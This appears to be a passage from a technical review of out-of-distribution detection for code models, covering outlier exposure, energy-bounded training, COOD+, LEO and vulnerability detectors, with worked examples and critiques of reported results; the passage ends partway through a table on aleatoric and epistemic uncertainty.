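The simplest method gives the POJ-104 classifier one more class, "none of these", and trains it on programs from elsewhere. The new class has its own weights in the last layer, and training adjusts them to whatever distinguishes the outliers from the 104 exercises. If the outliers all come from web servers, names such as `http` and `socket` are enough to recognise the new class, and the network can reach a low loss without using anything else. The web-address parser would probably end up in the new class. The program that counts pairs in the wrong order contains neither name, and its nested loop still raises the score for "sort", so it would probably keep that label.

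Another method replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class:

qₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ))

These values don't have to sum to one, so all 104 can be close to zero, in which case the detector rejects the program. The method needs no outliers, because the programs for each exercise serve as examples of "no" for the other 103 outputs. But these are the only examples of "no" in training, so if no other exercise on the list compares array elements in a nested loop, the loop alone can produce a "yes" for sorting. In the earlier example with invented cues, the "sort" logit was 18 for the sorting program and 12 for the pair counter. If training subtracted 9 from this logit to set the boundary between yes and no, the sorting program would get 0.9999 and the pair counter 0.95.

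Experiments on images suggest that neither change helps much by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network with separate outputs on ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its average AUROC for unseen images was 88.8%, about the same as the 89.3% of an ordinary softmax classifier. Training on outliers raised these figures to 97.1% and 97.8%. Classifiers with a reject class did worse than ordinary ones, even when they too were trained on outliers.

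### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, the method behind those improvements, keeps the original outputs and trains the network to spread its probability evenly when it receives an outlier. The loss for one known program and one outlier is

loss = −ln p(true class) − λ × (1/K) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K)

The first logarithm comes from the known program and the sum from the outlier. The added term is smallest when all K probabilities are equal. For POJ-104, this minimum is ln 104, or 4.64, and the confidence is then just under 0.01. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ, the weight of the outliers, to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, and they usually started from a classifier they had already trained in the ordinary way. The OOD score is still minus the confidence.

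Their results on text are the closest to code. They trained one classifier to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, using Wikipedia sentences as outliers, and tested it on unseen text from other sources. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the unseen text, training with outliers cut the share of ordinary posts wrongly flagged from 42.4% to 4.9%. For a classifier of film reviews, the same error fell from 74.9% to 27.3%. Outliers can therefore help detect inputs that don't closely resemble them. In another test, a classifier of house numbers learned to detect emojis even though its outliers were photographs of natural scenes.

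The benefit depends on which outliers the network is trained on. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to known images, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new images. Shuffling the tokens of known programs could fail in the same way, since the network might learn only to recognise shuffled code.

Using outliers from more image classes raised the ten-class network's average AUPR from 78.5% with 10 additional classes to 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Further classes made almost no difference.

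Hendrycks and colleagues also found a problem in their text experiments that matters for code. They had to edit the Wikipedia sentences to resemble the known texts more closely. Otherwise, they write, the network may find "easy-to-learn cues" that reveal a text's group. It can then reduce the loss without learning much about the known classes, which makes the detector weaker.

### The energy-bounded loss

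Bui applied a related method to code, using a loss that Liu and colleagues developed for images. Instead of spreading the probability evenly, the loss sets limits on energy, the score that is low when the logits are large:

loss = −ln p(true class) + λ × [max(0, E(known) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(outlier))²]

The loss contains three terms, which the training procedure averages over many programs:

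- The cross-entropy, −ln p(true class), is the ordinary loss for known programs.
- The penalty on known programs is zero if their energy is at or below the margin m_in. Above it, the penalty grows with the square of the excess.
- The penalty on outliers is zero if their energy is at or above the margin m_out. Below it, the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall.

In both papers λ is 0.1. Suppose m_in is −23 and m_out is −5, the settings that worked best for Liu and colleagues with ten image classes. The known program, with an energy of −12.00, then has a penalty of 11², or 121. The web-address parser, at −8.03, has a penalty of 3.03², or 9.2. Multiplied by λ, these penalties become 12.1 and 0.92, both far larger than the known program's cross-entropy of 0.0006. In this example, the energy terms cause almost all of the change in the weights.

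Neither energy term is enough on its own. Adding 11 to every logit removes the penalty on the known program without changing its label. But if the network does this by changing the offsets in its last layer, the parser's energy also falls by 11, and its penalty rises from 9.2 to 197. To keep both penalties low, the network has to give known programs lower energy than unseen ones. This need not reduce accuracy on known programs, because labels depend on the gaps between logits, and the network can change a program's energy by raising or lowering all its logits together.

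Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin, which only required an outlier's energy to exceed a known input's by a fixed amount. The difference between the two energies stayed stable but the energies did not, and training was steadier with two margins. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published their paper, called the second margin redundant. The reviewer was still unconvinced after Liu and colleagues replied, but accepted that the second margin would be justified if it consistently improved accuracy.

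Outlier exposure and the energy penalty set different training targets for the same outlier. The next table shows both applied to the web-address parser, with m_out set to −5.

| Parser's logits | Confidence | Outlier exposure term | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, rest 0 | 0.967 | 7.96 | 9.2 |
| 4.9, rest −3.1 | 0.967 | 7.96 | 0 |
| All 8 | 0.0096 | 4.64 | 58.4 |
| All 0 | 0.0096 | 4.64 | 0 |

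The energy penalty requires small logits, whereas outlier exposure requires only equal ones, of any size. Under the energy penalty, one logit can therefore still stand out, as in the second row, where the parser gets a confidence of 0.967. After energy-bounded training, the detector has to use energy as its score, because confidence may still be high even on the training outliers.

### Results on code

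For code classification, Bui drew 60,000 C programs at random from CodeNet as outliers, using 42,000 for training, 12,000 for testing and 6,000 for validation. The known programs came from POJ-104. For method naming, the known examples came from Java projects and the outliers from 700,000 Java programs in CodeNet, split in the same proportions.

The table compares the energy score of each network after ordinary and energy-bounded training. FPR95 here is the share of known programs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unseen ones. The last two columns give accuracy for classification and F1 for method naming.

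| Task | Network | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, energy-bounded | Accuracy or F1, ordinary | Accuracy or F1, energy-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Tree-based convolutional network | 68.62% | 0.00% | 95.12 | 95.35 |
| Classification | Recurrent network | 92.55% | 5.96% | 84.59 | 85.92 |
| Classification | TreeCaps | 89.34% | 0.00% | 97.24 | 97.56 |
| Classification | Transformer | 88.85% | 0.00% | 93.49 | 93.80 |
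| Method naming | Tree-based convolutional network | 68.28% | 6.56% | 40.89 | 39.86 |
| Method naming | Recurrent network | 70.28% | 14.89% | 38.25 | 38.69 |
| Method naming | code2vec | 73.58% | 6.39% | 27.49 | 28.83 |
| Method naming | TreeCaps | 60.23% | 5.34% | 48.29 | 47.01 |
| Method naming | Transformer | 62.39% | 11.49% | 45.39 | 44.28 |

Every network improves greatly and loses little or no accuracy. The figures come from the preprint that Bui withdrew because of unspecified flaws in the experiments, so the exact values deserve little trust. Still, a small numerical error would not explain a fall from 68.62% to 0.00%.

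Energy-bounded training also made the method-naming networks somewhat more stable when Bui rewrote programs without changing their behaviour. The five rewrites were renaming a variable, inserting an unused string, swapping two independent statements, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, and turning a `switch` into `if` statements. Averaged over five networks and all five rewrites, the share of predictions that changed fell from 23.2% to 17.2%. The drop is 5.9 points before rounding, although Bui reports an average of 6.7. The largest drop was for code2vec on rewritten `switch` statements (29.31% to 18.02%), and the smallest was for the same network on swapped statements (19.55% to 17.29%).

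The loss doesn't compare a program with its rewritten version, so it is unclear why the energy terms would have this effect. The networks were also trained on 490,000 additional Java programs, which might have improved the encoder regardless of the loss. Training on the same code with another objective, such as predicting hidden tokens, could test this. The measure also counts a prediction as stable if it was wrong both before and after the rewrite.

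### Discarding 64% of the test methods

Bui then used the energy-bounded version of TreeCaps to look for OOD methods in the ordinary Java test set, which came from different projects than the training methods. Removing every method with an energy above −15.82 cut 64% of the test set and raised F1 on the rest from 39.86 to 74.38. Removing 64% at random gave an F1 of only about 44. One of the flagged methods was called `maybeFire`, for which the network had predicted the name `registry`.

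Bui's own results give this model a starting F1 of 47.01, not 39.86, which is the score of the tree-based convolutional network. The improvement would then be 27 points instead of 35. The random control doesn't fit either figure, because random removal from a large test set should leave F1 almost unchanged.

The F1 scores don't support Bui's description of the flagged methods as ones on which the model is certain to fail. If F1 behaved like a simple average, the flagged methods would have an F1 of about 32, or about 20 if the overall figure really were 39.86. Either score is poor, but the network still recovered part of many names.

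Random removal is also too weak a comparison. Discarding the worst-scoring 64% of methods would raise F1 with any score that tends to be worse on misnamed methods. An ordinary classifier's confidence may be such a score, but Bui didn't test it. The case study therefore gives some evidence that energy identifies difficult methods, but not that those methods are OOD or that training on outliers was necessary to find them. As explained earlier, the 64% is very hard to reconcile with the FPR95 of 5.34%.

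### Margins that allow both groups the same energy

Bui reports choosing m_in from −3, −5 and −7, and m_out from −15, −19, −23 and −27. With these values, the loss doesn't require known programs and outliers to have different energies. Even the strictest pair, −7 and −15, penalizes known programs only above −7 and outliers only below −15, so both groups could have any energy from −15 to −7 without penalty. With −3 and −27, the shared range would run from −27 to −3.

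Of the two images from Liu and colleagues described earlier, the known photograph had an energy of −11.19 and the picture of a house number had −7.11. With margins of −7 for known inputs and −15 for unseen ones, neither image receives a penalty, so the energy terms would not separate them. With margins of −23 and −5, the penalties are about 139 for the photograph and 4.5 for the house number.

The mistake seems to come from the original paper. Liu and colleagues print the same two sets of values in their main text, where they are almost certainly swapped. Their supplement gives the best m_in as −23 for ten classes and −27 for a hundred, with m_out at −5 for both, and a plot there covers m_in from −10 downwards and m_out at −3, −5 and −7. Both papers also state that the loss penalises energies between m_in and m_out, a range that exists only if m_in is lower.

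Later descriptions agree that the formula itself is correct. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, explains that the loss keeps the energies of known inputs at or below m_in and those of outliers at or above m_out. *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*, from the OOD detection library pytorch-ood, computes the penalties for classifiers in the same directions. It sets both margins to −1 by default, so the two allowed ranges overlap only at −1. *energy ood*, the code Liu, Wang and colleagues released with the original paper, includes a command for repeating the training, but the instructions don't state the margins.

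Bui may have used the correct margins in the experiments and only copied the printed ones into the paper. Otherwise, the near-perfect separation would be surprising, though not impossible. If ordinary training had produced energies far below −15 for all programs, even the printed margins would raise the energies of outliers and leave those of known programs unchanged.

The threshold in the case study doesn't establish which margins were used. The value −15.82 lies between −23 and −5, as expected with the correct margins, but it also lies just below −15, the highest of the printed values for m_out. With the printed margins, many known methods could have energies above the threshold without penalty. That would explain why the detector flagged 64% of them, but not its FPR95 of 5.34%.

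### Recognising new programs or recognising CodeNet

A more serious objection to Bui's results would apply even with the correct margins. The training and test outliers both came from CodeNet, and Bui split them at random. The network could therefore do well on the test by learning how CodeNet programs differ from POJ-104 programs, without learning anything about programs that solve new exercises.

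Most of the test outliers probably solve the same problems as the training outliers, which the network was trained to give high energy. CodeNet has 4,053 problems, so 42,000 training outliers average at least ten per problem. Removing copied code, as in the published version, would not change this overlap.

The two collections may also be easy to tell apart using the clues mentioned earlier, such as C++ commands in POJ-104 and code that reads keyboard input in the Java submissions. Training a classifier on token counts alone would test this. If it separated the collections almost perfectly, a few such clues would be enough to produce Bui's result.

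A network that relied on these cues could give low energy to an unseen program from another source. Even if its encoder captured what was new about the program, the energy might not change. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina et al., 2025) shows that a known and an unseen input can have different embeddings but exactly the same energy if the embeddings differ only in directions that have no effect on the last layer's output. A layer that turns 600 numbers into 104 logits has at least 496 independent directions of this kind. Energy-bounded training can move the outliers it uses out of those directions, but it may not do the same for other programs. The paper proposes smaller embeddings, which leave fewer such directions, and a training penalty that makes the last layer more sensitive to the other directions.

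Bui's main argument for the method is that auxiliary outliers need no labels, so developers can easily collect them from any code-hosting site, such as GitHub. This is an advantage over labelling more exercises, and later work on code has kept the idea, including COOD+, a detector that Yan and colleagues built for code with comments. But *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that someone still has to scrape, curate or download suitable data. For a classifier of programming exercises, someone should also check that the outliers don't solve exercises on the list. If they do, the loss trains the network to reject programs for which it has a correct label.

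A filter that recognises CodeNet programs could still help someone who knows that all unwanted programs will come from CodeNet's websites. It would help little on a website where students submit answers to both listed and new exercises, because both kinds of answer would look as if they came from the same place.

### Testing on outliers from another source

Researchers could settle the question by testing the network on outliers from a source that supplied none of its training outliers. With Bui's existing data, for example, they could withhold 20 of the POJ-104 exercises, train the network on the other 84 with CodeNet programs as outliers, and test it on answers to the withheld 20. Those answers come from the same website as the known programs, so a network that had only learned to recognise CodeNet would give them low energy and accept them. Researchers should compare the results with those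 of the same network trained without outliers, since energy might detect some of the withheld exercises anyway.

CodeNet's programs come from two judge websites, so another version could take the training outliers from one website and the test outliers from the other. In both versions, the test should include CodeNet programs that solve listed exercises, to check whether the detector accepts them.

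Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on images, with training outliers from a large collection of web images and test outliers from six other collections. The table shows the average share of test outliers that each detector missed when it accepted 95% of the known images.

| Detector | Ten known classes | A hundred known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, ordinary training | 33.01% | 73.60% |
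| Confidence, outlier exposure | 8.53% | 58.10% |
| Energy, energy-bounded training | 3.32% | 47.55% |

Training on outliers helped with images from other sources, so a network can learn more from outliers than how to recognize their origin. But with a hundred classes, close to the 104 of POJ-104, the best of these detectors still missed almost half of the unseen images. It missed 16% in one collection and 67% in another, where Mahalanobis distance missed only 26% without training on outliers. These figures come from a single training run for each set of classes.

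In the closest comparison on code, Hu and colleagues tested an outlier exposure detector on the withheld exercises in CodeS. It did far worse than ordinary confidence on all three collections and was close to guessing on two. Because the benefit of outlier exposure depends so much on the choice of outliers, this counts against their particular detector more than against the whole approach. Still, it makes a result as good as Bui's unlikely to carry over to withheld exercises unless the outliers are carefully selected.

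## Unseen programs that differ by a line or a token

A solution to a withheld exercise usually differs from the known programs in many lines. The function below is one token away from an ordinary one:

```c
int larger(int a, int b) {
  if (a > b) return a;
  return a;
}
```

It should return the larger of two numbers, so the last `a` should be `b`. Programmers call this mistake a variable misuse. The function compiles, and nearly all of the encoder's input is the same as for the correct version. If the encoder averages one vector per token, changing one of these 23 tokens directly moves the average by only 1/23 of the difference between the two tokens' vectors. In a function of 200 tokens, the fraction is 1/200. (In a Transformer, each token's vector depends on the other tokens too, so the total change can be larger.)

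### Comparing a function with its comment

A comment describes what a function should do, so a detector can compare the code with it. COOD, a detector by Yan and colleagues, does this for code search, in which a model finds code that matches a user's description of a function. COOD is based on GraphCodeBERT, a Transformer pre-trained on six programming languages. Besides the code, GraphCodeBERT receives a graph of how values pass between a function's variables. The same network encodes the comment and the code as separate vectors, each averaged over its tokens. COOD scores the pair by the cosine similarity of the two vectors and marks it as OOD if the similarity is low.

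Training uses batches of 64 matching pairs from GitHub. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of comment i to function j, the loss for comment i is

loss = −ln [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

This contrastive loss is the cross-entropy of a classifier that picks the right function for each comment out of the 64 in the batch. A second term is the cross-entropy for picking the right comment for each function. Similarities are divided by a temperature τ of 0.07, which turns small differences into large logit gaps. If a comment has a similarity of 0.8 to its own function and 0.3 to each of the others, the gap is 0.5/0.07, or 7.1, and the right function gets a probability of 0.95.

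Yan and colleagues tested four kinds of OOD pair:

- **Other domain:** a question from Stack Overflow with the code from its accepted answer.
- **Mismatched comment:** a GitHub function with the comment of a different function.
- **Shuffled comment:** the right comment with 20% of its selected words in a random order. Punctuation and common words such as "the" stay in place.
- **Buggy code:** the right comment with a function in which a program has planted a variable misuse.

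The table gives AUROC on Python. The first row shows the best result in each column from six combinations of an existing training method and score.

| Detector | Other domain | Mismatched comment | Shuffled comment | Buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method without OOD examples | 82.55% | 73.21% | 68.03% | 53.89% |
| COOD | 86.60% | 99.85% | 72.82% | 49.17% |
| Energy-based classifier trained on OOD pairs | 98.96% | 91.18% | 98.37% | 94.78% |
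| COOD+ | 98.80% | 99.53% | 98.02% | 97.90% |
| COOD+, similarity only | 93.91% | 99.89% | 82.57% | 52.56% |
| COOD+, rejection classifier only | 96.49% | 74.27% | 97.53% | 95.71% |

COOD's near-perfect result on mismatched comments follows from its training. Each batch of 64 matched comment-function pairs also yields 4,032 mismatched pairs, and the loss trains the model to give these low similarity. The test on mismatched comments therefore repeats the training task with new functions, although Yan and colleagues call the method unsupervised because they gave it no OOD examples.

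Training never compares a correct function with its buggy version. A comment such as "returns the larger of two numbers" fits either version far better than it fits the other 63 functions in a batch, so the network can reach a low loss without separating the two. None of the methods trained without OOD examples did much better than guessing at detecting buggy functions, and on Java they all scored between 46% and 50%.

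### Learning from a few OOD pairs

COOD+ includes OOD examples in its training data. Yan and colleagues replaced 1% of the training pairs with OOD pairs for each of the four scenarios, 4% in all.

They also changed the contrastive loss. For an ordinary function, the new loss penalises any wrong comment whose similarity comes within 0.2 of the right comment's. For an OOD function, it penalises any similarity above 0.2, even to the function's own comment. A small rejection classifier then receives the comment vector, the code vector, their difference and their sum, and estimates the probability that the pair is ordinary. The final score, which is high for ordinary pairs, is

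score = σ(similarity) × P(ordinary pair)

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, the first factor can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, while the second can fall to almost zero. The rejection classifier can therefore reject a pair by itself. Similarity matters most when the classifier gives two pairs about the same probability. For example, a similarity of 0.8 gives a first factor of 0.69, and a similarity of 0 gives 0.50.

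The last two rows of the table suggest that similarity catches mismatched comments, while the rejection classifier catches bugs and shuffled words. Both parts use vectors averaged over all tokens, yet the classifier reaches 95.71% on bugs. An averaged embedding can evidently retain information about a single wrong variable if training rewards the encoder for keeping it.

Combining them doesn't always help. On Java, COOD+ scored 91.11% on bugs, while the rejection classifier alone scored 94.09%. At a threshold that kept 95% of ordinary Java pairs, COOD+ missed 20.88% of the buggy ones.

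The objection to Bui's CodeNet outliers applies here too, because the training and test outliers for each scenario came from the same source. One generator planted all the bugs, so the network could learn how that generator chooses the wrong variable. Yan and colleagues chose a generator whose bugs look more natural than those of older tools. They avoided collections of real bugs, partly because these lack comments or cover other languages, and they acknowledge that synthetic examples may not reflect real software. A more informative test would train COOD+ on three scenarios and test it on the fourth.

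Such results may not transfer to real bugs. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors trained on planted bugs often exceed 90% accuracy in tests, but that fewer than 10% of their warnings on real software are correct. It attributes the difference to a mismatch between planted and real bugs, and proposes training on planted bugs first, then on real ones.

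Rarity alone could cause a drop this large, as it does for detectors of unseen programs. If one function in 100 has a bug and a detector correctly classifies 90% of both buggy and bug-free functions, only 8% of its warnings are correct, even if the real bugs look exactly like the planted ones.

### The effect on code search

Yan and colleagues also tested whether filtering out OOD pairs improves code search. They measured this by mean reciprocal rank, in which a query scores 1 if the right function comes first in the results, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The figures below are averages multiplied by 100.

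GraphCodeBERT scored 69.20 on the ordinary Python test set and 65.85 when OOD pairs from three of the scenarios replaced 15% of the test pairs. The test left out mismatched comments because they have no correct function to find. With COOD+ as both the search model and the filter, the score was 73.10.

This is higher than the 70.24 that COOD+ scored when the researchers removed exactly the planted pairs, so the filter must also have removed difficult ordinary pairs. If it removed all the planted pairs and 5% of the ordinary ones, those ordinary pairs would have averaged only about 16. Yan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary pairs it removed were of lower quality.

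A simpler reason to expect this improvement is that the filter scores each query together with its correct function. If their similarity is low, other functions are likely to rank above the correct one, so removing such pairs raises the average almost automatically. A real search engine doesn't have the correct function in advance, so it can't apply this filter. It could instead score the query against the function it is about to return, but the experiment did not test this.

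To train the energy-based classifier in the table, Yan and colleagues had to turn code search into a yes-or-no classification task, and its search score on the ordinary Python test set was only 50.11. Training a model to get a good OOD score can therefore make it worse at its main task.

### Vulnerability categories as unseen classes

Security flaws can be as small as a variable misuse. A program may check that an array index is below the maximum but not that it is at least zero. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue that numbers each category of such weaknesses. In *Deep Learning-Based Out-of-distribution Source Code Data Identification*, Nguyen and colleagues treat a category absent from training as OOD. Their detector, LEO, is designed to find the few statements that make a function vulnerable, because the rest of the function may look like any other code.

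LEO replaces the names in a function with neutral ones such as `var1` and turns each statement into a vector. A selection network gives each statement a probability of being relevant. The method keeps or drops statements at random according to these probabilities, and a classifier labels the function "vulnerable" or "safe" from the statements that remain.

The selection network could encode the label in its choice of statements. For instance, it could always keep the first statement of a vulnerable function and the second statement of a safe one, whatever they contain. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues also train the classifier on random selections that keep each statement with probability one half, so the classifier has to use the statements' content. However, the main objective has no penalty for keeping too many statements, and dropping a statement can never add information about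 the label, so it is unclear how strongly the method favours short selections.

The next step, cluster-contrastive learning, deals with the variety within a label. A buffer overflow, in which a program writes outside the memory reserved for it, can come from an unchecked copy or a bad array index. Pulling all vulnerable functions towards one point would hide this difference, so LEO groups the vulnerable functions in each batch by similarity, pulls the members of each group together and pushes the groups apart. After training, it clusters the training embeddings and uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster as the OOD score.

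Nguyen and colleagues used DiverseVul, a collection of C and C++ functions that covers 150 CWE categories. They trained LEO on the vulnerable and safe functions of one category and tested whether it could recognise vulnerable functions from another category as unseen. The last column of the table gives the share of unseen functions that LEO missed when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the known ones.

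| Training category | Unseen category | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, LEO | Missed by LEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect authorization (CWE-863) | Improper authentication (CWE-287) | 80.28% | 87.06% | 33.33% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 75.60% | 84.37% | 51.70% |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | Memory buffer errors (CWE-119) | 69.97% | 77.59% | 68.85% |
| Improper authentication (CWE-287) | Use after free (CWE-416) | 67.93% | 76.75% | 69.71% |

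LEO had the highest AUROC in all ten of the main comparisons, including those with two or three training categories, but in most of them it missed more than half of the unseen functions. Its best result may come from a very small test set. The error rates in that comparison, for LEO and six other methods, are all multiples of 1/66 or 1/65, which suggests about 66 unseen functions. If so, LEO missed 22 of them and the next-best method missed 31.

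When the researchers removed cluster-contrastive learning and the random selections together, LEO's average AUROC fell by 13.51 points, to about the level of softmax or slightly below. The statement selection therefore doesn't seem to be the source of the improvement, but it's unclear which of the two removed parts matters more.

The test may also reward detecting vulnerable code rather than recognising a new category, because the unseen functions are all vulnerable while the known ones include safe functions. Suppose half the known functions were safe, and a score separated vulnerable code from safe code perfectly but ignored the category. It would rank unseen functions above the safe ones every time and above the known vulnerable ones half the time, for an AUROC of 75%. Testing on safe functions from the unseen categories as well would show how much of LEO's result comes from detecting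 vulnerable code.

A classifier's label can be correct even for code from a new category, so even a perfect detector of new categories would not show that the label is wrong. For a classifier with the labels "vulnerable" and "safe", a new CWE is a covariate shift, like an unfamiliar project, because "vulnerable" is still correct. It would be a semantic shift for a classifier that has to name the CWE and doesn't have the new one on its list. Nguyen and colleagues treat identifying OOD code as a separate task from detecting vulnerabilities, and propose using it to give a warning before detection. The warning can be useful, but a system that discarded every flagged function would also discard vulnerabilities that the classifier had found.

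### Whether a bug is a distribution shift

Yan and colleagues count buggy code as out-of-distribution because a model trained on high-quality code may struggle with it. The statistical case for this is reasonable. In a collection of mostly working functions, `larger` will rarely end in `return a` after a comment describing the result as the larger number. If many functions in a test set contain such mistakes, its P(X) differs from that of the training data, where X is the comment and code together.

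The argument against treating buggy code as out-of-distribution is that GitHub functions also contain mistakes. Nobody removed them all before training, so a single buggy function could have come from the same source as the training data. Correctness also depends on what the programmer intended. The faulty version of `larger` always returns its first argument, but it would be correct, if oddly written, under the comment "returns the first number". A detector that receives only the code can't tell whether the programmer intended this behavior.

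Both positions are defensible. A set of programs with unusually many bugs comes from a different distribution, but each bug in it can still be ordinary, and a buggy program can still have the correct label. In code search, for example, the faulty `larger` may still be the best match for a query about finding the larger of two numbers.

The results for COOD and COOD+ support treating bugs as a separate problem. Detectors trained only on ordinary pairs did little better than chance on bugs. COOD+ detected them after training on labelled examples of one type of bug, which is how an ordinary bug detector learns.

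### Vulnerability detectors on unfamiliar code

A security patch often changes only a line or two, so comparing a function before and after its patch is a natural way to test small differences. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) collected 8,065 such pairs in C and C++, all involving flaws in how code handles memory and other resources. They kept both versions of a function in the same data split and held out whole projects, flaws disclosed in 2024, and groups of similar patches.

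Even before the shifts, a fine-tuned CodeBERT labelled only 61.4% of functions in the whole test set correctly, and Qwen2.5-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter language model, labelled 62.7% correctly. Guessing would give 50%. For long functions, the researchers supplied only the changed lines and some code around them, so a real scanner would have a harder task.

CodeBERT's accuracy was 57.4% on the newer flaws and 51.7% on the unfamiliar projects. It labelled both versions correctly in 39.5% of pairs on familiar data, 19.8% on newer flaws and 18.9% on unfamiliar projects. Ievtushenko and colleagues compare these figures with the 25% expected from independent guesses and conclude that the model systematically misjudges the edit.

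Their own numbers point to a different failure. Each pair counts as two right answers, one or none, and a pair has exactly one right answer when both versions get the same label. The accuracy is therefore

accuracy = share with both right + ½ × share with the same label

For unfamiliar projects, this means the model gave the code the same label before and after the patch in about 66% of pairs (2 × (51.7% − 18.9%)). It reversed the labels in about 15%. For newer flaws, it gave the same label in about 75% of pairs and reversed the labels in about 5%.

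The researchers also tested distance as an OOD score, using embeddings from an early layer of CodeBERT without fine-tuning. They rescaled the embeddings so that every direction varied equally, then measured the distance to the nearest training example. The average AUROC over the three shifts was 73.9%. This was the best result from many combinations of layers and settings, apparently chosen on the same test groups, so it is probably somewhat inflated. A simplified Mahalanobis distance reached 54.7% at best.

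Distance from the training data partly predicted errors, with accuracy falling from 83.4% in the nearest tenth of the test set to 47.9% in the farthest. But the classifier did better on the newer flaws than on the unfamiliar projects, even though the newer flaws were farther away on average. Ievtushenko and colleagues found that patched functions from unfamiliar projects lay closer to the average vulnerable training example than to the average patched one. This could explain why the classifier wrongly flagged just over half of them as vulnerable.

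*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* finds that models become similarly worse at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones when the whole dataset changes. It tests models on BenchVul, which has 50 vulnerable functions and their patched versions for each of 25 dangerous CWEs. The accuracy of UniXcoder, another pre-trained code model, fell from 77.6% on held-out data from BigVul, the collection it was trained on, to 51.9% on BenchVul. It caught 91.2% of the vulnerable functions in BenchVul, but its precision was 51.1%, so it must have labelled about 89% of all the functions vulnerable.

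Unfamiliar code is only one possible cause. The model may also have learned from bad labels, since earlier checks cited in the paper found that only 25% of BigVul's samples were valid vulnerability fixes. Training on TitanVul, a cleaner dataset assembled for the same study, raised UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul to 76.7%, and adding 100 synthetic vulnerable functions per category raised it to 87.4%.

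Part of that last gain may come from the model recognising the style of the synthetic code, because the researchers used the same method to generate training functions and to fill gaps in BenchVul. For hard-coded passwords and keys (CWE-798), they had only 21 real examples, so at least 29 of the 50 vulnerable functions in the benchmark must be synthetic. Accuracy on this category rose from 60% to 83%. The paper reports no overlap between the two sets of synthetic functions, but they could still share a style.

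Models can also do poorly on a category they were trained on. Use after free, in which a program uses memory it has already released, was the weakest category for UniXcoder trained on TitanVul (58%) and for CodeBERT in tests by Ievtushenko and colleagues (54.2%), although CodeBERT had 1,636 training examples of it. *VULPO* (2025), which trains a language model to detect vulnerabilities in context, explains that finding this flaw often requires following released memory along several paths through a program. More examples of short code fragments may not teach a model to do that.

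The results for *VulnLLM-R*, a reasoning model, are more encouraging. Its F1 score was 0.719 on Python flaws from CWEs absent from its vulnerability training, against 0.723 on the full test set. On C, it did better on the unseen categories (0.776) than on the full set (0.737). A version without the reasoning training lost 37.6% of its score on Python and 12.9% on C. However, the underlying language model had probably encountered many of the unseen categories in pre-training, so the experiment gives good evidence that reasoning helps a model apply what it has already learned, but weaker evidence about wholly unknown kinds of flaws.

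Sometimes a function alone doesn't contain enough information to determine its label. A function that copies `n` bytes into a buffer is safe only if every caller checks `n` first. The same text can be "safe" in one project and "vulnerable" in another, and no score computed from that text can separate them. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) argues that evaluations without such context have underestimated language models. In its tests, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, labelled both versions correctly in up to 37% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

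## Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong are three different things

A function that copies `n` bytes into a buffer is familiar if the training data contain thousands like it, but its label is still uncertain because it depends on the function's callers. Other programs are unfamiliar but easy to label, or familiar but confidently mislabelled. An OOD score estimates how much a program differs from the training data, and confidence indicates how strongly the model favours one label over the others, but neither establishes whether the label is wrong.

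The table gives invented examples for a classifier of programming exercises.

| Program | Unlike the training data? | Model torn between labels? | Label wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bubble sort, like most training answers to the sorting exercise | No | No | No |
| An answer to exercise 26, which is identical to exercise 62 | No | Yes | About half the time |
| A program for the smallest of ten integers, adapted from an answer for the largest, that still calls its variable `max` | No | No, it chooses "largest" | Yes |
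| A merge sort, when all training answers use bubble sort | Yes | No | No |
| Another merge sort, with 0.5 for "sort" and 0.4 for "merge two lists" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The web-address parser | Yes | No, its confidence is 0.967 | Yes |

A detector that rejected every unfamiliar program would rightly reject the parser, but it would also reject two correctly labelled merge sorts and accept the mislabelled `max` program. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would accept both wrong labels and reject one of the merge sorts.

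On real code, a model's accuracy can vary widely from one set of unfamiliar programs to another. Li, Chen and Yang trained a method-naming model on files by one developer of the search engine Elasticsearch. Its accuracy was 45.7% on validation files. On files by three other developers, none of whom had contributed to the training set, it was 45.2%, 24.9% and 23.3%.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

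Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the model trains on more examples of the same kind, because the input doesn't determine the label, as with the answer to exercises 26 and 62. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to settle which model is right. The torn merge sort is an example, since training on more merge sorts would probably remove the doubt. Li, Chen and Yang attribute aleatoric uncertainty to noise in the labels, and epistemic uncertainty to the choice of the model's weights and structure.

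A single softmax output can't separate the two. One remedy is an ensemble, several networks that start training from different random weights. Suppose two networks each divide their probability between two labels:

| Program | Network A | Network B | Entropy of the average prediction | Average of the two entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to exercises 26 and 62 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
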